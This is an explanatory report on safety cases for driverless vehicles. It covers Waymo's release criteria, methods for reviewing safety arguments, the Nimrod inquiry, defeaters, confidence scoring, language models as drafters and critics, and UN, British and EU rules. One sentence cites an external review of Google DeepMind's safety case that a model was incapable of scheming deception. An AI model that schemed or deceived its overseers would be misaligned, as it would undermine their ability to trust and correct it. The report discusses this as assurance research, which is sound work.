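Setting the targets first is good practice, but missing one does not automatically stop a release. Favarò and colleagues write in a footnote that "no criterion dominates the others" and that the criteria have no formal order of priority. The board combines the twelve results into an overall judgement. A single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked releases in the past. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target "will delay the approval process", which is firmer but still not a veto.

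The twelve criteria are therefore formally thresholds, but the board decides how strictly to enforce them. Waymo's procedure would apparently allow the board to approve a release that broke a limit on passing school buses, whereas the constraint definition would rule out that release in that form, however few crashes it had.

Favarò and colleagues call the choice between average outcomes and acceptable behaviour in single events a "false choice", because Waymo measures both. They are right that a developer needs both measurements, but the developer must still decide what to do when one improves and the other worsens, as when a release has fewer crashes than the last one but more illegal passes.

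The board has options besides approval and rejection. It can install the software on a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow more miles in one city than another, or exclude some conditions, such as dense fog. Excluding the conditions in which a release fails can bring it back within a constraint. A mileage cap limits net risk but usually can't bring a release within a constraint, because it doesn't change how the cars drive. If the cars pass 1 in 500 school buses illegally, halving their mileage halves the number of violations and the expected harm, but the cars still pass 1 in 500.

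#### The case credibility assessment

Waymo's writers use what they call a case credibility assessment to check the safety case itself. It has three parts:

- **The argument:** Is each criterion reasonable, and do the criteria together support the top claim?
- **The evidence:** Did staff produce it rigorously, and does it cover enough situations?
- **The implementation:** Do staff actually follow the methods that the safety case describes?

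The writers apply a standard template to each criterion. The main claim is that the criterion is a suitable way to judge some aspect of the driving. It is supported by the claims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it. For collision avoidance, the criterion is that the software does at least as well as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. The writers have to defend that choice of driver as well as the test results.

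Waymo records all this in tables instead of GSN diagrams, using a modified form of claims-arguments-evidence. Favarò and colleagues added columns for limitations and counter-arguments to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports a conclusion. In the counter-arguments column, the writers note which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The shuttle argument would benefit from both columns. Under G5, for instance, the writer would have to state that no injury data exist for wheelchair users and explain why the operator did not wait for such data.

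The safety specialists who write the case did not develop the test methods. Those who own the methods check that the case describes them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This separation helps, although all these people work for Waymo.

#### What outsiders cannot check

Waymo has published its methods but not its safety case. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 work as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the evidence column in their template links to internal documents. They give no numerical targets for the twelve criteria, although other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. They also say the criteria are not meant to be sufficient on their own.

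An outsider can therefore judge whether Waymo checks sensible things, but not whether a particular release passed. For example, after the August 2025 release, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. Stopping for school buses falls under criterion 7. The release may have met a lenient target, the board may have approved it even though it missed a strict one, or nobody may have tested that behaviour thoroughly enough to notice the change. Each problem would need a different fix. Waymo could show which one occurred by publishing the target and test result for stopping for school buses.

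## Finding the flaws in a safety case

A reviewer with full access to a safety case still has to find its defects, and the documents often run to several hundred pages, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes. Reading them from front to back wastes effort, because a defect near the top of the argument can make everything below it irrelevant. If the main claim covers the wrong streets, nobody needs to check 500 test records from those streets. A better order is:

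1. The top claim: does it say what "safe" means, for which version of the system and in which conditions?
2. The assumptions: is each one true, and does the argument survive if it is false?
3. The inferences: could the larger claim be false even if all the smaller ones below it were true?
4. The evidence: is it accurate, does it concern the system and conditions in the claim, and is there enough of it?
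5. Omissions: which dangers, people or unfavourable results does the case leave out?

Omissions are the hardest flaws to find because there is no text to check. The reviewer should list the ways the system could hurt people before reading the case, because afterwards it is easy to think only of the dangers it covers. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a step-by-step process for reviewing GSN diagrams that Tim Kelly of the University of York devised.

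### A flawed argument

Here is an invented example. A company wants to run driverless delivery vans past a primary school and submits this argument:

- Claim: The vans are safe at the school crossing.
- Assumption: Children cross only while the crossing guard is on duty.
- Smaller claim A: The vans detect pedestrians. The software found 99.9% of the pedestrians in 20,000 test images.
- Smaller claim B: The vans stop for pedestrians they detect. In 500 track trials at 30 km/h, a van stopped every time for a dummy on the crossing.
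- Smaller claim C: The vans have a good record. They have driven 200,000 miles without injuring anyone.

The top claim fails because "safe" has no threshold. The company agrees to replace it with a claim specific enough to be false: the vans fail to stop for a child on the crossing at most once in 10,000 encounters, at speeds up to 30 km/h and in any weather in which they operate.

To test the assumption, the reviewer watches the crossing for two afternoons and sees 12 of 80 children cross after the guard has gone home. The vans therefore have to be safe around children even when the guard is absent.

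The inference also has a gap, because A and B could both be true and a van could still hit a child who runs out from between parked cars. The van would detect the child immediately and brake as well as it did in the trials, but too late. The argument needs another claim, that the vans slow down before any child appears. We also can't infer much about encounters from the 99.9% figure. A van takes many images each second, so it may miss a child in one image and detect them in the next, or it may miss the same small child in every image.

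The evidence is too weak for the new claim. By the 3/n rule, 500 trials without a failure support only an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, which is 60 times the agreed limit. According to the trial reports, all the dummies were adult-sized and the track was dry. For C, 200,000 miles without an injury are compatible with a rate as high as 15 injury crashes per million miles, about four times Waymo's human benchmark.

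Finally, the reviewer asks for the vans' logs and learns that safety attendants took control nine times near the crossing, which the case omits. It also omits that vans stop to unload just before the crossing and hide children from other drivers, which the crossing guard could have pointed out if anyone had asked.

Real reviews find similar defects. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of a certain kind of deception. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, steps without a justification, and unresolved doubts. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, listed the reasons to doubt every element, and then criticised each other's work.

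If two reviewers read the whole safety case separately, they can use the overlap between their lists of defects to estimate how many they both missed. If one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimate is about four. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to miss the same subtle defects.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had brought fuel and heat together, and a duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in 2004.

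Three organisations produced the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that proper work would have prevented the accident.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. A reviewer could have found this defect just by checking whether BAE had finished assessing each hazard.

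Thirty years of successful flight were weaker evidence of the Nimrod's safety than many of those involved thought when they assumed it was "safe anyway". Even if no such fire had happened in that time, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit of only one every ten years across the fleet. The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for an ageing aircraft whose design had changed.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Many safety cases were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, or described the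 aircraft as designed and ignored its age. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

Haddon-Cave also recommends Kelly's list of traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known defect because a redesign would be too expensive. Another is the false confidence people get from a large, colourful diagram.

The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. It also recommended that they be short and that front-line staff have a major role in writing them. Haddon-Cave reported in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations.

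### Whether arguing for safety creates bias

Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies STPA, draws a more radical conclusion from Nimrod. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe". Because of confirmation bias, engineers whose goal is to prove a system safe will concentrate on whatever suggests that it is. The company with the delivery vans, for instance, might attribute the nine takeovers to nervous attendants.

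Leveson proposes to stop basing certification on arguments for safety and to have analysts look for ways the system could become dangerous. One team used STPA to look for ways an American missile defence system could launch a missile by accident, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component was working as intended, so an argument that the components were reliable would have missed them.

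The psychological point is plausible, and some people who work with safety cases agree with it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. But Leveson also writes in her slides that the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases, which overstates the review's findings. Haddon-Cave blamed the way these organisations produced this particular case, along with old design flaws and years of cuts and reorganisation, and has since called safety cases "invaluable".

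Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety case rules as a regulator and later helped design Australia's, replied to Leveson's paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias matters and says it is why the British and Australian systems rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by the regulator. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim and says the published North Sea data do not support it.

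Other defenders doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer badly from it. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety case assessors. The contributor saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. These are experienced people's impressions, and bias is hard to notice in one's own profession.

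Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argued that a prescribed process avoids the bias because engineers follow it rather than selecting what to tell the regulator. This is too optimistic, because an analyst using STPA still chooses which losses and contexts to examine, and someone who wants the system approved can choose them narrowly. A hazard analysis also doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody still has to argue that it is.

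Wilkinson's reply also has a weakness, because an outsider's challenge works only if the outsider actually makes it, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not read the reports. The most practical response to Leveson is to have people who gain nothing from approval search for hazards before anyone drafts the argument, and to require that the argument address everything they find.

### Recording doubts: defeaters and Assurance 2.0

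A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, as the attendants' nine takeovers do. Others weaken the support for a claim without suggesting that it is false, as the adult-sized dummies do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that all safety engineers question their own arguments, but often leave their doubts implicit. Once they write the doubts down, reviewers can check whether anyone has answered them. The templates include the defeater that personal bias has affected the case.

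Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method based on this idea. The method allows only five kinds of step in the argument, including decomposition, which divides a claim into parts, and evidence incorporation, which links a claim to the evidence for it. Each step needs a "side claim" that justifies it. For example, a writer who divides a safety claim into claims about 20 hazards has to support the side claim that there are no other important hazards.

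*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives that users of the method take in turn. In the positive one, they build a sound argument. In the negative one, they look for defeaters and try to resolve them. In the residual one, they consider the remaining doubts, which someone must accept before the case is complete.

For each defeater, the writers can either show that it is wrong, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or keep it as a residual doubt. The table below lists three invented defeaters for the hospital shuttles. Its columns follow *Defeater Cards* (2026), which recommends recording why a reviewer raised each doubt and how much it could weaken the argument.

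| Doubt | Why the reviewer raised it | What follows if it is right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors may miss a light touch | All the staged collisions involved firm contact | A shuttle could drive off with someone against it | Answered: in 3,000 trials with light contact, the sensors missed none |
| Next year's ambulance journeys may differ from last year's | The hospital is moving its emergency entrance | The simulated failure rate no longer applies | Mitigated: the shuttles avoid the new approach road until engineers have tested them there |
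| Close, fast passes may be a poor guide to injuries | Nobody has injury data for wheelchair users near these shuttles | The shuttles could increase the risk to wheelchair users | Residual: disability groups accept a six-month trial in which staff review every near miss |

*Defeater Cards* stresses that the reasons matter most when someone dismisses a doubt, because a later reviewer must be able to check that decision. It also recommends recording the assumptions behind the decision, so that people revisit it if circumstances change.

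Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers and reviewers have considered doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. This is a stricter standard than plausibility, because an argument can seem plausible only because nobody has looked for objections. But people can be wrong about what is credible, and the system can change. Even if a judgement that Waymo's cars stopped for school buses had been indefeasible in July 2025, the software release of August 2025 would have overturned it. A developer therefore has to reopen the list of defeaters after each update.

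Accepting residual doubts is the easiest part of the method to abuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says that the case fails if nobody can eliminate or mitigate a significant doubt, but notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for "significant". A developer under pressure could leave an awkward doubt unresolved by calling it minor. The people who would bear the risk should therefore have a say in whether to accept it, as the disability groups do in the example.

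### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator reading a long argument may want to know how confident to be in its conclusion. The 95% figures for trials and miles are only part of the answer, because they account for chance but not for a wrong assumption or a missing hazard. Researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument.

The simplest method is to count how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, the writers have resolved. A "Baconian probability" of 9|10 means they have resolved nine of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* points out that the method doesn't define how much each resolved doubt should increase confidence. The count is also easy to manipulate. If the one unresolved doubt is whether the brakes work, the writers can add 90 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 99|100. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating"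 defeaters.

More elaborate methods combine an analyst's confidence in each piece of evidence, step by step, into a single figure for confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which separate disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence about it. One used weighted averages.

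Graydon and Holloway took the examples that the methods' own inventors had published and changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the twelve methods, they found a case in which the result was implausible. One method used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete:

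| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list of hazards is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. A regulator who saw only the final figure would not know that the hazard analysis was worthless.

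In another example, an argument covered 21 hazards. Bad evidence about one of them lowered the score for the top claim only from 0.80 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. In the first case, good results in many places outweighed a serious failure in one, which is also the main objection to net risk. A reviewer can avoid this by judging each branch separately and rejecting the argument if any essential branch is too weak.

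The inventors of one method presented it to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. This is weak support, because the experts had no data on how accurate the method was. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until researchers have tested them properly. For example, they suggest testing whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents.

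### Whether safety cases work

There is very little good evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where much of the method originated, yet they call the evidence base "poor" in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. They found almost no research into whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study of effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on interviews with practitioners and a review of literature that contained very little systematic data. The York researchers describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

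Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review, by the consultancy Vectra for Britain's safety regulator, that found good support for the view that safety case rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions were mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review collected perceptions, so it can't show that accidents became rarer.

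It is almost impossible to test directly whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose a country has one major offshore disaster every 20 years, and safety cases halve the rate. Researchers would need about 180 years of records to have an even chance of showing this at 95% confidence, even if nothing else changed in that time. Habli and colleagues add that companies rarely publish their safety cases and that few would pay to develop the same system twice to compare the results. They also note that other safety methods are subject to the same difficulty, so Leveson's observation that safety cases have almost no evidence behind them is not by itself a reason to prefer an alternative.

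Evidence about reviewers is just as limited. Two safety assessors interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) said that cases written with commercial software tools were usually easier to review. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 Master's students judged how strongly various premises supported a conclusion. When a student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 categories on a five-point scale. Professionals may be more consistent, but if they aren't, whether a developer passes could depend on the day the reviewer reads the argument.

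Testing whether safety cases help reviewers find errors would cost much less than testing whether they prevent accidents. Researchers could plant ten defects in the evidence for a system, give the evidence to two groups of reviewers, only one of which also gets a safety case, and count the defects each group finds. With nine reviewers per group, each group would have 90 chances to find a defect. If safety cases raised the share found from 50% to 70%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, it would need more reviewers, because some defects are easier to find than others and some reviewers are better at finding them.

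### Language models as writers and critics

Several research groups now use large language models to draft safety cases or look for defeaters, mainly to save time and compensate for human error. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 works on the subject for NASA. Eight of them reported a study of the models' performance, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown the models to be effective.

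The studies measured the wrong things. Four tested a model's knowledge of notation, such as how many elements a GSN diagram has, although the answers are in manuals online. Six tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one of these, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, and it fully matched more than half of those that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman object that the model may have seen the published example in its training data, and that such examples are far smaller than real safety cases. Counting matches also gives a model no credit for valid doubts that people missed, which are the ones a reviewer most needs.

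Language models have improved greatly since those studies, so current ones would probably do better on the same tests, but the objections to the tests themselves would remain. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses larger cases. It examines 171 defeaters that a model generated for two industrial safety cases, one with 317 elements for a car's adaptive cruise control and one with 506 for the collider's protection system. People first judged the defeaters by hand, and the study then tried to automate that judgement. This can show whether the defeaters are well made, but not what share of the real defects the model finds.

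*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) says that most tools for drafting whole arguments rely on what the model learned in training rather than on documents about the product. Their arguments follow the notation correctly, but the reasoning can be unsound or contradict the facts. The paper's own system drafts from the product's documents. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) finds that models and people link claims differently. Reviewers can't rely on familiar warning signs, such as clumsy structure, to spot a weak argument written by a model.

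*LLMs as Judges* turns criteria for a good GSN argument into formal rules and has an LLM review arguments against them. This suits the mechanical parts of a review, such as finding a claim without evidence. It is less suited to discovering that children cross after the guard has gone home, because that fact isn't in the documents.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle. If engineers come to understand their system through the effort of writing, a model that drafts the argument could remove most of the benefit while producing a better document. Graydon and Lehman similarly argue that the thinking is the hard part and can't be automated away, and they point out that nobody knows how well people supervise a model's draft.

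Models are therefore safer to use for criticizing a safety case than for drafting one. A bad doubt wastes some of an engineer's time (working through 171 doubts at 20 minutes each takes 57 hours), but a convincing argument for a false claim may get people hurt. Even as a critic, a model should have to outperform simpler alternatives. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing it with reviewers who have a checklist of common defeaters. The experiment with planted defects would also work for this comparison, with one group using a model and the other a checklist.

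## What regulators require and who accepts the case

In most countries, a public authority has to accept a driverless vehicle's safety case or grant a permit before the company can release the vehicle onto public roads, however thorough the company's own review. Under American federal law, the company releases the vehicle and the regulator intervenes afterwards if something goes wrong.

| Rules | Top claim | Who sets the threshold | Who reviews the case | If the claim proves wrong |
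|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | The manufacturer, within a general standard | The national authority that grants approval | The manufacturer reports and fixes the problem, and can lose its approval |
| Great Britain | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Ministers | The approval authority, then the transport secretary | Sanctions, and prosecution for misleading safety information |
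| European Union | No more overall risk than comparable manual driving | The manufacturer | A national approval authority or a testing body acting for it | The manufacturer remains responsible, and authorities can order a recall |
| Germany | Several claims that conflict | The regulations, inconsistently | The federal vehicle authority, and a state authority for the operating area | The authority revokes the permit |
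| United States (federal) | None about how the software drives | NHTSA, case by case | Nobody before release | A recall |
| California | The vehicles are safe to operate on public roads | The state | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The department restricts or suspends the permit |

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

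Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected this to take about a month.

The law firm Sidley describes the main duties in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which is based on the January 2026 draft of the global version. A manufacturer has to:

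- run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with internal and independent audits
- write a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- monitor the vehicles in service, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities

The rules contain few fixed tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on pass-or-fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Sidley says the rules set no numerical thresholds for performance. They require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which leaves the manufacturer to argue, for example, whether a robotaxi that brakes for no visible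 reason causes the crash when another car runs into it. A safety case that adopts this requirement therefore needs to define "cause" or count such crashes regardless of fault.

#### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires a driverless system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". A separate guidance document will explain how to apply this requirement. A proposed amendment to that document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do. Manufacturers could compare their software with a reference driver, show that it behaves in certain ways, or combine the two, and regulators would not presume that either approach is better.

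Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard by proving different things. One might simulate thousands of conflicts and show that its software avoids more collisions than a model of an attentive driver. The other might show that its vehicles yield to ambulances, slow down near crowds and stop for school buses. An authority that wants evidence about ambulances will have to ask for it, because the first manufacturer's simulations would not cover a car that stops in front of an ambulance without coming close to a collision.

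The guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect. The draft covers the structure of safety cases and the thresholds for reporting critical events, but according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026) it adds no new obligations.

Part of the drafting concerns when a problem found in service counts as an unreasonable risk. SAE, the American engineering association, proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that the risk is unreasonable. This is sensible for a sensor that occasionally misreads a shadow, but a manufacturer whose cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses could argue that the risk was still reasonable because nobody had been hurt. If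 the safety case limited illegal passes, that argument would not be enough.

#### One authority decides for many countries

Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally recognise one another's approvals. A Swiss delegate asked whether the Regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

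Much therefore depends on a single reviewer. A manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be least demanding, and people in other countries would bear some of the risk. Auditors are only a partial safeguard, since they can confirm that a company follows its procedures and still miss errors in its safety argument. Authorities may demand demonstrations and further tests, but they need staff who know which tests to ask for. The drafting group has listed a review of mutual recognition as future work.

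Remote assistance is also on the list of subjects that the first version of the UN rules does not address. A wrong answer from remote staff can cause a car to pass a stopped school bus, so a developer should write its own constraint on remote assistance rather than wait for the UN.

The group is also considering who counts as a road user, and the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss the idea further. Including animals would change what a manufacturer has to show, because the system's duties to "other road users" would extend to dogs as well as cyclists.

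### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before it can legally drive itself without a person monitoring it. It must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Nolte and colleagues explain that "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act follows the constraint definition here, because a vehicle with an excellent crash record would still fail if it ran too many red lights.

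Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles, written with two aims:

- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers
- road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without them

The second aim concerns total harm, and vehicles can meet the first aim without meeting this one. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless taxis cause 0.7 injuries per million passenger-miles, human-driven cars cause 1, and buses cause 0.1. If the taxis replace 10 million passenger-miles by car and 40 million by bus, they prevent 3 injuries among former car users and add 24 among former bus users. Total injuries rise by 21, even though the taxis are safer than the cars.

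#### The draft safety principles

The statement was still a draft when the government consulted on it in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the department promised to publish a response. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one, and lists ten principles. Several closely match constraints that Koopman and Widen recommend:

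| Draft principle | What it adds to an overall crash rate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | A separate check on illegal driving | How many violations are acceptable |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | No "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users | Which groups, and what is disproportionate |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | A duty to detect and follow their instructions | How quickly a car has to clear an ambulance's path |
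| 9. Operate only within design limits | A duty to respond when the vehicle may exceed them | What response is good enough |
| 10. Take account of local conditions | Comparisons with sober, attentive drivers who obey the rules, in similar places | How to estimate those drivers' crash rate |

The ten principles are weaker than constraints in that a vehicle can fall short on one without automatically failing the test. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether a vehicle passes, which means giving them serious weight, but may balance them. The requirements to travel safely and legally are firm.

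The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, local collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. These are good reasons not to require proof of a crash rate before release, but the government could still set numerical limits on common events, such as red lights run per 10,000 encountered, which a trial could measure in months.

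Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for a machine. The department replied that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also feared that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that could prevent deaths. The department therefore decided how strict the standard should be partly by estimating total harm, which is reasonable even for someone who holds the constraint view.

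Its plan for testing the standard is to assess driving behaviour. Driving examiners and vehicle engineers in two government agencies have adapted the framework for assessing human examiners to cover automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane-keeping. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

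The department expects vehicles that behave like such drivers to improve road safety overall. The bus example shows one way this expectation could be wrong. Examiners could also miss a mistake that no competent human would make, such as moving off with a pedestrian trapped underneath, because they may never have had a reason to test for it.

#### After authorisation

A vehicle that passes will remain under supervision. The transport secretary must publish an annual assessment of how well the national fleet is meeting both aims. The Act also creates powers to demand data and impose sanctions, and provides for independent investigation of incidents. Nolte and colleagues note that giving false or misleading safety information is a crime, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions and exercised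 due diligence. Safety case writers therefore have a strong reason to record unfavourable results as well as good ones.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the automotive term "unreasonable risk" but defines it by comparison with human driving. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is almost the same as positive risk balance, so a claim of "no unreasonable risk" may mean something different in a European safety case than in an American one.

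The definition also counts occupants and other road users together in one total, so a vehicle could meet it while shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians. A European Commission report had opposed such a shift in 2020.

#### The indicative risk target

The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. A manufacturer can use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

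At an average of 30 miles per hour, the suggested limit equals one death per 300 million miles, about a quarter of the American death rate per mile. Because the limit is set per hour, it allows more deaths per mile for slower vehicles. It equals one death per 100 million miles for a shuttle averaging 10 miles per hour and one per 600 million for a coach averaging 60.

No manufacturer could demonstrate this rate by driving before release. By the 3/n rule, that would require 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles operating ten hours a day about five and a half years. Even Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. The safety case has to rely on simulation, design analysis and less serious events, so the authority's main task is to judge whether this evidence supports the rate.

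The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued in its comments on the draft that authorities should set acceptable safety levels, and that these levels should cover serious injuries as well as deaths and become stricter over time. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a limit on them would be easier to check and would cover more of the harm.

#### Limits for particular situations

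The Regulation requires vehicles to obey traffic rules and lists situations in which they must avoid a collision, so it does not rely on the total alone. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town or on a rural road must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

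For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the limit depends on the time to collision, which is how long the two would take to collide if neither changed speed. The published values fit this formula:

minimum time to collision = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is how hard the automated vehicle can brake, ρ is the delay before it starts braking, and τ is the time it needs to reach full braking. The vehicle has to avoid the collision whenever it has more time than this. With a speed difference of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, the minimum is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

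For a shuttle with standing passengers, the assumed braking is only 2.4 m/s², and the minimum rises to 3.63 seconds. The law therefore allows some collisions with other vehicles that harder braking would prevent, presumably because harder braking could throw passengers to the floor. But when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the assumed braking is 6 m/s², even with people standing. Legislators have decided whose safety comes first, so engineers don't have to.

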